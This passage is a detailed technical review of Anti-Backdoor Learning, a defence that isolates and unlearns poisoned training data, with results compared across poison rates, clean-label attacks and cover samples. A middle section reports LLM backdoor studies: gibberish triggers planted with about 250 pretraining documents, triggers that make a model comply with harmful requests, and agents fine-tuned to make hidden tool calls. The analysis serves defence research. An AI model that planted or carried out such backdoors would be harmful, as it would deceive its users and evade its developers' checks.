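Li and colleagues had tested ABL at a low poison rate in 2021, with much better results. They poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 training images, 1% of the set, and isolated the same number. ABL reduced the ASR from 99.52% to 3.01% for BadNets, from 97.11% to 3.16% for Trojan, from 99.48% to 8.58% for Blend, and from 99.87% to 13.36% for Dynamic. All four final rates were lower than at a poison rate of 10%, some slightly and others clearly.

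They did not report isolation precision for this test, and the ASR is consistent with a wide range of values. If precision were only 20%, the isolated set would hold 100 poisons, and the other 400 would be among the 49,500 kept images. At equal loss, the pressure to unlearn the trigger would still be about 25 times the pressure to relearn it.

Clean accuracy also suggests that precision may have been high in the BadNets run. Clean accuracy was 88.13%, compared with 86.11% at a poison rate of 10%, where every isolated image was poisoned. Raising the loss on several hundred clean images would probably have lowered clean accuracy.

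Pan and colleagues used ABL as a detector on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, removed the images it flagged, and counted the poisoned images that remained. The recall values in the table are calculated from these counts.

| Attack | Poison rate | Poisons | Poisons missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.05% | 25 | 7 | 72% |
| BadNets | 1% | 500 | 32 | 94% |
| BadNets | 5% | 2,500 | 365 | 85% |
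| Blend | 0.05% | 25 | 19 | 24% |
| Blend | 1% | 500 | 41 | 92% |
| Blend | 5% | 2,500 | 1,023 | 59% |

The last row is doubtful, because elsewhere the paper gives ABL's recall for the same attack at the same rate as 93.4%, which would leave only 165 poisons undetected. For BadNets, though, ABL's recall shows no sign of collapsing at low rates. It was higher at 1% than at 5%, and ABL still found 18 of the 25 poisons in a set of 50,000 images.

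These results depend on an isolation rate that a defender could not normally choose. In other tests, including one at a 0.05% poison rate, the recall and FPR that Pan and colleagues report imply that they isolated about 1.5 times as many images as there were poisons. If they did the same here, the 18 poisons they caught were in a set of about 38 images, so precision was close to 50%. A defender who did not know the poison rate and isolated the usual 1% would have set aside 500 images, at most 25 of them poisons.

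Pan and colleagues count a defence as a failure if more than 30 poisons remain, because they found that this many can still produce an ASR above 30%. By this standard, ABL narrowly failed against both attacks at a 1% poison rate. It could not fail at 0.05%, since there were only 25 poisons to begin with.

### Why the tests disagree

ABL found 72% of the BadNets poisons at a 0.05% poison rate in one study, but 2% of the Pattern poisons at 0.3% in the study by Guo and colleagues. The isolation rate cannot explain this gap, because Guo and colleagues isolated far more images, and isolating more images from a given ranking never catches fewer poisons. Their poison rate was also six times higher. Differences in the training before the split are more likely causes, although the triggers also differed.

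Pan and colleagues followed the hyperparameters of the original papers, which for ABL on CIFAR-10 means 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1. Guo and colleagues trained for 10 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01. With that training, the network learned the patch when it appeared in 2,500 images, but it may not have when the patch appeared in only 150. If it didn't, Guo and colleagues split the data too early for the split to work.

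The use of LGA may also differ. Guo and colleagues describe training normally with SGD, the standard optimiser, and then ranking the losses. They do not mention LGA, but they say their settings follow each defence's official code, so they may have used it without describing it. If they did not, nothing kept the loss on the easy clean images from falling while the network was still learning the trigger.

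In that case, their result at a 5% poison rate would also support the idea that the low learning rate, more than the number of classes, accounted for the high precision on GTSRB. Precision was also about 95%, since p and ρ were equal, whereas Li and colleagues measured 26% on CIFAR-10 without LGA at a learning rate of 0.1. A low learning rate may therefore help isolation when poisons are common, because clean images take longer to reach a very low loss, but hurt it when poisons are rare.

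To separate these explanations, one could repeat the test at 0.3% with both learning rates, with and without LGA, and measure recall every few epochs. If the split came too early, recall should rise with further training. The current evidence shows that ABL can fail almost completely at 0.3%, but it doesn't show that this failure is inevitable.

### A fixed number of poisons in a growing dataset

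For large language models, the poison rate can be lower by several orders of magnitude. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, studied how many poisoned samples an attacker needs in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of general text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using proportionally more text for larger models. The attack made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

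The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and at none with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

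Any rule that isolates a fixed percentage of the data does worse as such a dataset grows. With K poisons among N examples, the ceiling of ρ/p on precision becomes K/(pN), so each doubling of the dataset halves the ceiling once pN exceeds K. Measured in tokens, isolating 1% of the data would limit precision to 0.35% for the smallest model and 0.016% for the largest. For the largest model, the defender would isolate 2.6 billion tokens, of which at most 420,000 would be poisoned. A perfect ranking would still put every poison in the isolated set, so deleting that set could work, though it would remove 1% of the data. ABL's unlearning loss, however, would act almost entirely on ordinary text.

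The defender could isolate a fixed number of documents instead. That removes the falling ceiling but requires a more accurate ranking as the poison rate falls. The largest model's training data would amount to about 155 million documents if they had the same average length as the poisons. If 0.01% of the clean documents had a loss as low as the poisons, there would be about 15,500 of them, compared with 250 poisons. The number may be large in practice, because web text contains many copies of licences and page templates, which a model soon learns to predict well.

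ABL's recommended split can also come too early. According to Anthropic, the backdoor appeared between about 45% and 75% of the way through training with 250 poisons, and from about 20% to 25% with 500. ABL recommends splitting the data 20% to 30% of the way through. With 250 poisons, the model would have seen only 50 to 75 of them by then and would show no sign of the backdoor.

The poisons in this attack would not have a low loss even later in training. Their gibberish is made of tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000, so even a model that had learned the attack perfectly would have a loss of roughly 12 per token on that part of the document. A filter for unusually high loss would suit this attack better. The finding about the number of poisons is more relevant to low-loss isolation when the attacker wants a fixed, predictable output.

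Souly and colleagues also offer a possible reason why dilution protects the model so little. When they packed more poisons into each batch, the attack needed more poisons in total. They suggest that the model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, in which case the attack needs fewer poisons when they are spread thinly across batches. This would fit the image results, where the model learns the trigger later at a low poison rate but still learns it.

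The number of poisons needed varies by behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs that fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a language model used as an agent, to make hidden calls to software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisons reached an ASR of 90%, even when poisons made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near that boundary, the result depended on the random seed, and the training loss did not predict it. The excess of clean data again did not protect the model. The paper does not test whether per-example losses would have revealed the poisons.

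Some backdoors need far more poisoned documents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes a four-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens and then through several further stages. With 2,500 or 50,000 poisoned documents, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after all the training, even when the model had 32 attempts at each. At a poison rate of 0.1%, ten times that of the 50,000-document run, it worked on 20%. Each result comes from a single run, and the later training may have weakened the backdoor. Even at a 0.1% poison rate, if a defense isolated 1% of the data, at most 10% of the isolated samples could be poisoned.

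## High poison rates and the poisons left behind

When poisons are common, a defender can easily find some of them but may miss most of the rest. On CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 50%, isolating 1% of the images catches at most 500 of the 25,000 poisons. That leaves at least 24,500 poisons, or about 49.5% of the remaining training set.

### Why precision gets easier

Precision rises with the poison rate even if the ranking does not improve. Without LGA, a BadNets-poisoned image on CIFAR-10 was about 3.2 times as likely to be isolated as a clean one, which gave a precision of 26% at a poison rate of 10%. The same ratio would give 76% at a poison rate of 50% and 88% at 70%, because a smaller share of the images would be clean.

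The ranking should also improve, since the network sees the trigger more often. *BackdoorBench* (2024) reports a larger loss gap at high poison rates and an abrupt rise in precision. The 500 images ABL isolated were all clean at a poison rate of 5% and all poisoned at 10%. The jump is probably specific to that set-up, because Pan and colleagues found that ABL caught 85% of BadNets poisons at 5%.

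LGA may widen the gap further. If its switch depends on the batch's average loss, as seems likely, and the poisons have a loss near 0, training holds the average loss on clean images near γ/(1 − ρ). With γ = 0.5, that is 0.56 at a poison rate ρ of 10%, 1.0 at 50% and 1.67 at 70%. A loss of 1.67 corresponds to a 19% probability on the correct label, so the network would have learned little of the clean task before the split. That makes the poisons easy to pick out but leaves the network more to learn in the next 60 epochs.

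High precision is also less useful when poisons are common. Unlearning needs a precision above the poison rate, so even 70% precision is not enough at a 70% poison rate.

### ABL at poison rates of 50% and 70%

Li and colleagues tested ABL on CIFAR-10 at these rates, keeping the isolation rate at 1%. Without a defence, every attack had an ASR of 100%.

| Poison rate | Attack | ASR after ABL | Clean accuracy without defence | Clean accuracy after ABL |
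|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | BadNets | 4.98% | 75.31% | 70.52% |
| 50% | Trojan | 16.11% | 70.44% | 68.56% |
| 50% | Blend | 27.28% | 69.49% | 64.19% |
| 50% | Dynamic | 25.74% | 66.15% | 61.32% |
| 70% | BadNets | 5.02% | 74.80% | 70.11% |
| 70% | Trojan | 29.29% | 69.46% | 68.79% |
| 70% | Blend | 62.28% | 67.32% | 64.43% |
| 70% | Dynamic | 69.36% | 66.15% | 62.09% |

The ASR for BadNets hardly changed between poison rates of 50% and 70%, while those for Blend and Dynamic more than doubled. Li and colleagues conclude that ABL remains effective against BadNets up to 70% and against the other three attacks up to 50%. This conclusion is generous for Blend and Dynamic, because the model still classified about a quarter of triggered images as the target class at 50%. Pan and colleagues count a defence as successful only if the ASR is below 20%.

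ABL lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 to 5.3 points, but the poisoning itself lowered it more, since the same network reached 89.12% when trained on clean data. The accuracy figures at 70% poisoning are somewhat puzzling because the number of clean images falls from 25,000 at 50% to 15,000 at 70%, yet accuracy without a defence drops by at most about two points and doesn't change for Dynamic.

### Why a small sample can be enough

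If all the isolated images are poisons, the pressure to unlearn the trigger is (1 − p)/(ρ − p) times the pressure to relearn it, at equal loss. With p = 1%, that factor is 11 at a poison rate of 10%, 2.0 at 50% and 1.4 at 70%. The factor stays above 1 at any poison rate below 100%, which is enough for BadNets because unlearning carries over to every image with the same patch.

Dynamic's pattern varies from image to image, so the network can stop responding to the 500 isolated patterns and still respond to others, and the poisons in the kept set continue to reinforce that response. Blend is harder to explain this way because its pattern is always the same, but the pattern is faint and mixes with the photograph underneath, so its appearance probably varies more than that of an opaque patch. Trojan also has a fixed pattern, yet its ASR reached 29.29%, so variation in the trigger cannot be the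 whole explanation.

Which poisoned samples are isolated may matter too. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) studies how to remove the influence of manipulated data when a developer has identified only part of it, and assumes that this part is a uniform random sample of the whole. ABL instead isolates the poisons that the network learns most easily. For Blend, these may be the images in which the pattern shows most clearly, and the network could still respond to less obvious cases after unlearning them. Repeating the stress test with 500 randomly chosen true poisons would show how much this matters. It would also rule out poor isolation as the cause, which the published results cannot do because Li and colleagues did not report precision at 50% or 70%.

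More recent results also show a large difference between triggers, even at a poison rate of 10%. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* reports that, after ABL, the ASR is 0.70% for BadNets, 7.04% for Blend and 94.21% for Dynamic. This version of Dynamic also adds cover samples, which are triggered images that keep their correct labels, so the varied trigger may only partly explain the high ASR.

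### Deleting the suspects

This transfer does not help a defender who only deletes the isolated images and retrains, because the new model learns the same backdoor from the remaining poisons. That is why, in Li and colleagues' BadNets test, retraining left the ASR at 100% with 1% of the images isolated but reduced it to 11.21% with 20% isolated.

Retraining from scratch was essential. When Li and colleagues instead fine-tuned all layers of the backdoored network on the same 40,000 kept images, the ASR was still 99.12%. Keeping the isolated images but shuffling their labels gave an ASR of 30.23%, and relabelling them with a model trained on the kept set gave 21.26%.

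Goel and colleagues show that a detector with no false positives may still miss too many poisons. They poisoned 1% of the training data with a white patch, then removed a random share of the poisons, but no clean samples, and retrained. Removing 80% of the poisons did not remove the backdoor; on CIFAR-10, 100 poisons remained. A different method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, weakens the parts of the network most important to the identified poisons. It removed the backdoor with only 10% of the poisons identified, but it also significantly reduced accuracy. *Potion* (2024), a follow-up on unlearning poisons, calls the drop severe.

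The recall that deletion requires rises with the poison rate. To leave no more than K poisons in a set of N examples, the defender needs

recall ≥ 1 − K/(ρN)

With K = 30, the limit Pan and colleagues use for a successful defence, the required recall on CIFAR-10 is 94% at a poison rate of 1%, 99.4% at 10% and 99.9% at 50%. Even 30 remaining poisons may be too many. *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* (2024), which trains a model mainly on a subset it judges to be clean, reports a noticeable rise in ASR with fewer than five poisons in that subset.

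As the poison rate rises above a fixed isolation rate, isolation can catch only a shrinking share of the poisons. At a poison rate of 50%, isolating 20% of CIFAR-10 leaves at least 15,000 poisons among the remaining 40,000 images.

Raising the isolation rate doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Pan and colleagues used ABL's ranking to remove suspected poisoned samples from CIFAR-10 at poison rates of 20% and 50%. The recall column is calculated from their counts.

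| Attack | Poison rate | Poisons | Poisons missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 20% | 10,000 | 4,590 | 54% |
| BadNets | 50% | 25,000 | 1,944 | 92% |
| Blend | 20% | 10,000 | 4,965 | 50% |
| Blend | 50% | 25,000 | 13,959 | 44% |

All four results fall far short of the 30-poison limit. At the 20% poison rate, the isolated set was probably large enough to hold every poison. Pan and colleagues' figures imply that they isolated 30% of the data in other tests at this poison rate. If they did so here, the 15,000 isolated images included only 5,410 of the 10,000 BadNets poisons, along with 9,590 clean images. Deleting them would reduce the poison rate only from 20% to 13%.

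Pan and colleagues explain that many detectors get worse at high poison rates because the features of clean and poisoned data become more alike. The detectors they name compare features, so the explanation doesn't directly cover ABL, which ranks samples by loss. It also doesn't fit the BadNets results, where recall was much higher at a 50% poison rate than at 20%.

Some of that increase may come from isolating more images, but the isolation rate used at 50% poisoning is unclear. It can't again have been 1.5 times the number of poisons, because the isolated Blend set would then have needed 26,459 clean images, and the data contained only 25,000. Without the isolation rate, we can't tell whether a recall of 44% is better or worse than chance. The table is good evidence that deletion based on ABL's ranking can fail at high poison rates, but weaker evidence about why it fails.

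### When most labels name the target class

A large number of dirty-label poisons also changes how common each label is. Suppose an attacker picks half of the CIFAR-10 training images at random, adds a trigger to each and relabels them all "airplane". The 25,000 poisons and the 2,500 unpoisoned airplanes then make up 55% of the training set, and each of the other nine labels makes up 5%. At a poison rate of 70%, "airplane" makes up 73%.

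A network can lower its average loss by matching its predictions to each class's share of the training labels, before it has learned to recognise anything. At a poison rate of 50%, it would assign every image a probability of 55% for "airplane", the target class, and 5% for each other class. A clean airplane would then have a loss of 0.60 and a clean frog a loss of 3.0, although the network could not yet tell them apart, so the clean images with the lowest loss would all be airplanes.

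This advantage should fade once the network has learned the trigger. In this example, the ten classes are equally common among images without the trigger, so "airplane" is no longer a better guess than any other class. Some of the advantage persists, however, if the attacker relabels only images from other classes, because all 5,000 real airplanes then remain, compared with about 2,200 clean images in each other class. If the network assigns each class a probability equal to its share of these images, the loss is 1.6 on clean airplanes and 2.4 on other clean images.

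The bias is therefore most likely to matter for triggers the network learns slowly, and for defenders who isolate a large share of the data. In those cases, unlearning would raise the loss on real members of the target class, and deletion would leave too few of them. But the bias can't account for all of ABL's errors. If Pan and colleagues isolated 15,000 images in the BadNets test with 20% poison, at least 4,590 of the clean ones came from other classes, because CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 real airplanes.

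### Whether to use such data at all

Li and colleagues respond to ABL's failures at a 70% poison rate by arguing that nobody should train a model on such a dataset. This is sensible advice for someone who knows the poison rate. Even a perfect defence would leave only 15,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, and an attacker who controls most of a dataset has probably damaged it in other ways.

But Li and colleagues also assume that the defender does not know how much of the data is poisoned, and ABL does not estimate it. A defender would need some other warning sign to follow the advice.

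Label counts could reveal a high poison rate. In a dataset that should have ten equal classes, a label with a 73% share would be hard to miss. That share would be less suspicious in data with naturally unequal classes, and an attacker could spread the poisons over several target classes.

Low clean accuracy is another possible sign. *BAN* (2024), a paper on backdoor detection, reports that the clean accuracy of an undefended model under BadNets fell from 93.48% at a poison rate of 1% to 86.09% at 30% and 77.83% at 50%. To notice the drop, the defender needs test images from a trusted source and some idea of what accuracy to expect. If the test images come from the same half-poisoned collection, triggered images that the model assigns to the target class are counted as correct. The measured accuracy would then be about 89%, which might not cause concern.

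*DLP* (2024), which proposes a defence that starts from a filtered 1% of the data, argues instead that attackers will avoid high poison rates because high rates make a backdoor easier to expose. This is plausible for a large dataset, where a few hundred poisons are often enough to plant a backdoor. It is less convincing for a small fine-tuning set, where the same number could make up a large share of the examples.

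Half-poisoned data can still be useful too. *DLP* reports an ASR of 4% and a clean accuracy above 90% at a poison rate of 50%. The side-branch defence in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, which isolates no examples, kept the ASR near 0% in most tests at poison rates from 1% to 50%. But clean accuracy fell at poison rates above 30% for WaNet and above 40% for Dynamic. WaNet adds cover samples equal to 20% of the data and Dynamic adds 10%, so at a poison rate of 50%, only 30% of the images have no trigger under WaNet and 40% under Dynamic.

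## Poisoned images whose labels are correct

Checking labels won't reveal clean-label poisons, such as real airplane images with the trigger added. These images are also hard to isolate by their low loss, because the network can fit them using either the trigger or the airplane. If it uses the airplane, the image's loss will look like that of any other airplane image. When a frog is relabelled "airplane", the network can fit the image only by using the trigger or memorising the image.

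### How the object competes with the trigger

Suppose there are only two classes, and the network adds up the evidence from the object and the trigger. The object shifts the raw score by 2 towards the image's true class, and the trigger, once learned, shifts it by 5 towards "airplane". The loss is ln(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the total score in favour of the image's label.

| Image, labelled "airplane" | Loss before the network learns the trigger | Loss afterwards |
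|---|---|---|
| Clean airplane | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Frog with the trigger | 2.13 | 0.05 |
| Airplane with the trigger | 0.13 | 0.001 |

Before the network learns the trigger, a poisoned airplane image with a correct label has the same loss as a clean airplane image, so loss can't distinguish them. Once the network has learned the trigger, the poisoned image has a lower loss than either a clean image or a mislabeled poison, because the object and the trigger support the same label. A correct label therefore makes a poison easier to isolate only if the network learns the trigger early.

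Clean-label poisons also teach the trigger more slowly. Once the network can recognise the objects but before it learns the trigger, the gradient on the label's raw score has size 0.88 for the relabelled frog and 0.12 for the airplane with the trigger, so the frog pushes the network about seven times as hard towards using the trigger. At the very start of training the two push equally hard, since the network can't yet recognise either object. The size of this difference depends largely on whether the network learns the trigger before the class.

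Besides a grid, the CL attack adds noise that makes the object harder for a network to recognise. This favours learning the trigger over the object, and makes a clean-label poison more like a dirty-label one. Li and colleagues' loss curves are consistent with this explanation. The network fitted CL poisons as quickly as most dirty-label ones, but was slower to fit poisons from SIG, whose stripes leave the object recognisable, and from FC, another attack with correct labels.

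### Measured recall and precision

Clean-label poison rates are easy to misread because they can refer to the whole training set or to the target class. Each CIFAR-10 class is a tenth of the training set, so poisoning 5% of the whole set means poisoning half of the target class. A clean-label attack with one target class can poison at most 10% of the whole set.

Three studies measured how well ABL isolates clean-label poisons on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. Chen and colleagues tested SIG and CL. Guo and colleagues tested two poisoning rates of Freq, whose trigger is a high-frequency disturbance across the image. Pan and colleagues tested CL at a lower poisoning rate, along with Sleeper Agent and Narcissus, which both optimise the changes they make to the images. The precision column is calculated.

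| Attack | Poisons | Share of whole set | Share of target class | Recall | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 2,500 | 5% | 50% | 90.60% | 0.49% | 91% |
| CL | 2,500 | 5% | 50% | 92.52% | 1.44% | 77% |
| Freq | 2,500 | 5% | 50% | 93% | 1% | 93% |
| CL | 500 | 1% | 10% | 87.2% | 0.63% | 58% |
| Sleeper Agent | 500 | 1% | 10% | 73.4% | 0.77% | 49% |
| Freq | 150 | 0.3% | 3% | 1% | 5% | below 0.1% |
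| Narcissus | 25 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.07% | 0% |

For Freq, precision comes from the isolation rate of 5%, because the published FPR is too coarse to use.

The 5% rate for SIG and the first CL test is an inference. Chen and colleagues give the rate for both attacks as 8% of the whole set, or 80% of the target class, but their isolation figures are inconsistent with that rate. One defence they tested, DBD, flags half of the data, which is 25,000 images. Its recall of 38.36% and FPR of 50.61% for SIG give 24,999 flagged images if there are 2,500 poisons (5%), but 24,815 if there are 4,000 (8%). The results for CL show the same pattern. At 8%, ABL's precision would be 94% for SIG and 85% for CL, with recall and FPR unchanged.

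When poisoned images made up 5% of the whole training set, correct labels evidently didn't stop ABL from isolating them. Its recall for SIG and CL was within the range that Chen and colleagues found for dirty-label attacks, and in Guo and colleagues' tests, its recall for Freq was close to its recall for the dirty-label patch. But these conditions favour the defender, because half of all airplanes carry the trigger and the isolation rate roughly matches the poison rate.

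Precision is lower at 1% partly because Pan and colleagues isolated about 750 images when only 500 were poisoned, so precision could not exceed 67%. The 58% precision for CL is close to that maximum.

DBD had much more trouble with correct labels. It first learns features without labels, then flags images whose labels don't fit those features. A clean-label poison has no false label for DBD to find, whereas ABL needs only a trigger that the network learns quickly. In tests by Chen and colleagues, DBD's recall was 38.36% for SIG and 58.72% for CL. Flagging half the data at random would give 50%.

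### Deleting clean-label poisons

Clean-label poisons that escape isolation may also do less harm. Pan and colleagues deleted the images ABL flagged and trained a new model on the rest. With CL, 64 poisons remained, but the ASR fell from 100% to 6.32%. With Sleeper Agent, 133 remained, and the ASR fell from 76.7% to 7.63%. Both counts of remaining poisons are well above their limit of 30, which they base on tests of BadNets and Blend.

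This is probably because the object competes with the trigger. When few poisons remain, the network can fit them as ordinary members of the class without relying much on the trigger. The remaining poisons may also be the ones in which the trigger is hardest to learn, since ABL removed those with the lowest loss. Deletion can therefore work at a recall that would be too low against many dirty-label attacks.

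Poisons are harder to isolate when the network is pretrained, whether or not their labels are correct. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet with poisoned CIFAR-10 images. ABL caught 48.4% of Sleeper Agent's poisons, with an FPR of 5.35%, and 61.2% of those from HTBA, another clean-label attack, with an FPR of 4.67%. Both attacks poisoned 5% of the whole fine-tuning set. ABL did about as badly with dirty-label attacks in the same settings, catching 59.8% of BadNets poisons and 49.3% of Blend poisons at a poisoning rate of 20%. The main difficulty here therefore seems to be that the network already has features that make the clean task easy, as with the pretrained language models, rather than that the labels are correct.

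This time, deletion didn't work against Sleeper Agent, whose attack success rate fell only from 98.7% to 80.1%. About 130 poisons remained, nearly the same number as when the network was trained from scratch, but the fine-tuning set was only a tenth the size of the full training set.

### Rare and optimised triggers

When Freq poisoned 0.3% of the whole training set, its ASR was still 70% without a defence, but ABL caught only 1 or 2 of the 150 poisoned images. A random selection of the same size would catch 2 or fewer only about one time in fifty, which suggests that ABL's ranking was worse than chance at the low-loss end. Correct labels don't fully explain this, because ABL did almost as badly against the dirty-label patch at the same poisoning rate. The early split may account for both failures.

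Narcissus is a harder case for the theory behind ABL. Its trigger is faint noise optimised to resemble the features networks use to recognise the target class. With 25 poisoned images, 0.05% of the training set, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time. ABL caught none of them, and the attack still succeeded 99.3% of the time after the images ABL flagged were deleted. Pan and colleagues explain that the poisoned images don't have the lowest loss early in training.

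Narcissus seems to be an exception to the argument by Li and colleagues that an effective trigger must be easy to learn, because the network learns much of what the trigger imitates from clean airplane images. So 25 poisoned images can be enough without standing out as unusually easy to learn.

This result shows only that the poisons weren't among the roughly 37 lowest-loss images that ABL isolated. Their losses could have been just above the cutoff, and a random selection of that size would almost always contain no poisons either. The low poison rate also contributes to the zero recall. At the same rate, ABL missed most of the Blend poisons too, so a recall of zero is less exceptional than it looks beside SIG and CL.

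Detectors that don't rely on loss have the same difficulty. Five of the six other existing detectors that Pan and colleagues tried also found no Narcissus poisons, and the sixth found 12%. Their own method found 92%, and deleting the images it flagged reduced the ASR to 9.68%, so removing the poisons stops the attack if the defender has a good enough way to find them.

Deleting training images does not reliably stop every trigger of this kind. Guo and colleagues optimised a clean-label trigger to evade their own defence. Its attack success rate was 71% on a poisoned model and 63% on a model trained on clean data. Most of its effect came from features that the network learns anyway, and no selection of training images would remove those.

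### The cost of unlearning a correct label

Even if the defender isolates correctly labelled poisoned images, unlearning them may weaken what the model has rightly learned. Raising the loss on a real airplane with the trigger weakens the link between the trigger and the class, but can also weaken the link between airplanes and their true label. If the image were a frog labelled "airplane", the defender would be weakening a false association.

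ABL's weighting could make this serious. Suppose 2,500 airplanes carry the trigger and the defender isolates 500 of them. Those 500 make up all of the unlearning term, while the 2,500 clean airplanes make up 5% of the kept set. At equal loss, the pressure to stop classifying triggered airplanes as "airplane" is about twenty times the pressure to keep classifying clean airplanes correctly. The network can do both by changing its response to the trigger, but only if it can distinguish the trigger from the features of an airplane.

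Zhao and Wressnegger report that, under CL, ABL lowered the clean accuracy of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 from 94.25% to 79.39%, the largest drop among their six attacks with that network. Chen and colleagues report a smaller drop under the same attack, from 94.84% to 87.60%. Zhao and Wressnegger say they poisoned half of the target class, or 5% of the whole training set, but the precision and recall they report for DBD imply 5,000 poisoned images, which is the entire class.

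Damage to the target class could explain the smaller drop, but not all of the larger one. CIFAR-10's test set has 1,000 images in each of ten classes, so a network that misclassified every image in the target class would lose at most 10 points of accuracy. Zhao and Wressnegger measured a drop of almost 15, so other classes must account for nearly 5 points or more.

Comparing attacks also weakens the case that correct labels are the main cause. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell by 7.2 points under CL but only 2.2 under SIG, whose labels are also correct. It fell by more than it did under CL with two dirty-label attacks, WaNet (9.5 points) and Refool (12.6). In Zhao and Wressnegger's experiments, Blend reduced accuracy more than CL did on the smaller WideResNet-16-1, and on Tiny-ImageNet CL reduced it the least of the six attacks, by 7.5 points. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes,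 so misclassifying every image in one class would lower accuracy by only half a point.

Li and colleagues found that clean accuracy rose with ABL, from 83.43% to 89.03% under CL and from 84.16% to 88.27% under SIG. The size of these gains is misleading because Li and colleagues used image augmentation when training with ABL but not when training the undefended models. A fairer baseline is ABL trained on unpoisoned data, which reached 88.41%. Accuracy was 0.1 points below this baseline under SIG and above it under CL.

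The stated poison rate is also puzzling. The paper gives 10% of the whole training set for both attacks, which would put the trigger on every airplane. The network would then never train on an airplane without the trigger, and 89% accuracy after unlearning would be surprisingly high. The actual rate for these two attacks may have been lower. In a separate test at 1% of the whole set, or 10% of the class, accuracy with ABL was 88.54% under CL and 88.78% under SIG, again with no drop in accuracy.

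Differences in how strongly the studies unlearned the suspected images could explain much of the disagreement. PIPD, the defence that Chen and colleagues propose, stops unlearning an image once the network no longer predicts that image's given label. Under CL, PIPD isolated every poisoned image and no clean ones, so every image it unlearned had a correct label. Accuracy was still 94.80%, compared with 94.84% without a defence. When Chen and colleagues applied both unlearning methods to the same isolated images, accuracy fell sharply as ABL's method lowered the ASR, but stayed high with PIPD's.

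Unlearning some correct labels therefore need not lower accuracy much, at least if the defender stops in time. Deleting the isolated images avoids the problem altogether. When Pan and colleagues removed the images ABL isolated under CL and retrained, clean accuracy was 94.7%, the same as without a defence. Measuring accuracy separately for the target class would show how much of the accuracy lost under ABL comes from unlearning correct labels.

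### Cover samples and conflicting labels

An attacker can also slow the learning of dirty-label poisons by adding cover samples, which are images that contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. Some frog images with the trigger are then labeled "airplane" and others "frog", so the trigger no longer determines the label.

This limits how far the trigger alone can lower the loss. With c cover samples from other classes per poison, an image with the trigger belongs to the target class with probability 1/(1 + c). A network that used only the trigger would have a loss of ln(1 + c) on the poisons, or 0.69 when c = 1. That is higher than the average loss of about 0.56 at which LGA probably holds clean images at a 10% poison rate. To go lower, the network has to learn finer differences between poisons and cover samples or memorise individual images, which takes longer.

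Guo and colleagues tested this with AdapBlend, a dirty-label attack that uses cover samples and different versions of the trigger in training and at test time. At an FPR of 5%, ABL's recall rounded to 0.00 whether 5% or 0.3% of the training set was poisoned. At the higher poison rate, it found at most 12 of 2,500 poisons, whereas random selection would find about 125. Its full ranking was also worse than chance, with an AUC below 0.5 at both poison rates. Unlearning the isolated images would not remove the backdoor, since almost none of them contain the trigger with the target label.

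This failure, unlike those at low poison rates, doesn't depend on poisons being scarce. Cover samples are the likely cause, but AdapBlend's weaker training signal could contribute. Guo and colleagues partly separated the two effects by adding cover samples to their ordinary patch attack at a 5% poison rate. They trained the model with one component of their defence, which uses only images whose labels match the model's predictions. The model learned the backdoor without cover samples, but with cover samples it stayed clean and the poisons had a much higher loss than clean images. The component itself probably widened that gap, so a comparison using ABL would be more direct.

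Results on WaNet, which also often comes with cover samples, give some further support. With 10% of the whole training set poisoned, Pan and colleagues found that ABL caught 28.1% of WaNet's poisoned samples, with a false positive rate of 13.5%. ABL isolated about 15% of the data, so it caught less than twice as many poisoned samples as random selection would. If their version of WaNet included cover samples, these would help explain why its faint warping is so much harder to isolate than BadNets' grid.

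Other attacks give one trigger several labels without using cover samples. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) examined "all-to-all" attacks, which move each triggered image to the next class, and untargeted attacks, which give it a random label. With BadNets and WaNet triggers on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate in the first ten epochs stayed below clean accuracy for all-to-all attacks and was sometimes near zero for untargeted ones. With a single target class, it quickly approached 100%. In an all-to-all attack, the network must recognise the object to work out the poisoned label, so it can hardly learn the backdoor before the clean task. *FLARE* measured success rates rather than individual losses, but its results fit the same explanation.

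Conflicting labels weaken the attack. Without a defence, AdapBlend's ASR was 82% at a 5% poison rate and 51% at 0.3%, while the patch attack nearly always succeeded at both rates. When Guo and colleagues added cover samples to Freq, a clean-label attack, its ASR fell to 2% at both rates. The network could already fit Freq's poisoned images by recognizing the object, and training on the cover samples encouraged it to ignore the trigger.

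### Whether PIPD withstands AdapBlend

Chen and colleagues disagree with Guo and colleagues about whether PIPD can stop this attack. PIPD starts from the images with the lowest loss, finds parts of the network that respond differently to them, and uses these responses to search for more poisoned images. Chen and colleagues report that PIPD reduced the ASR from 96.46% to 1.19%. Guo and colleagues measured a recall of 0.00 at both poison rates, and say that PIPD works only when the data contain no cover samples.

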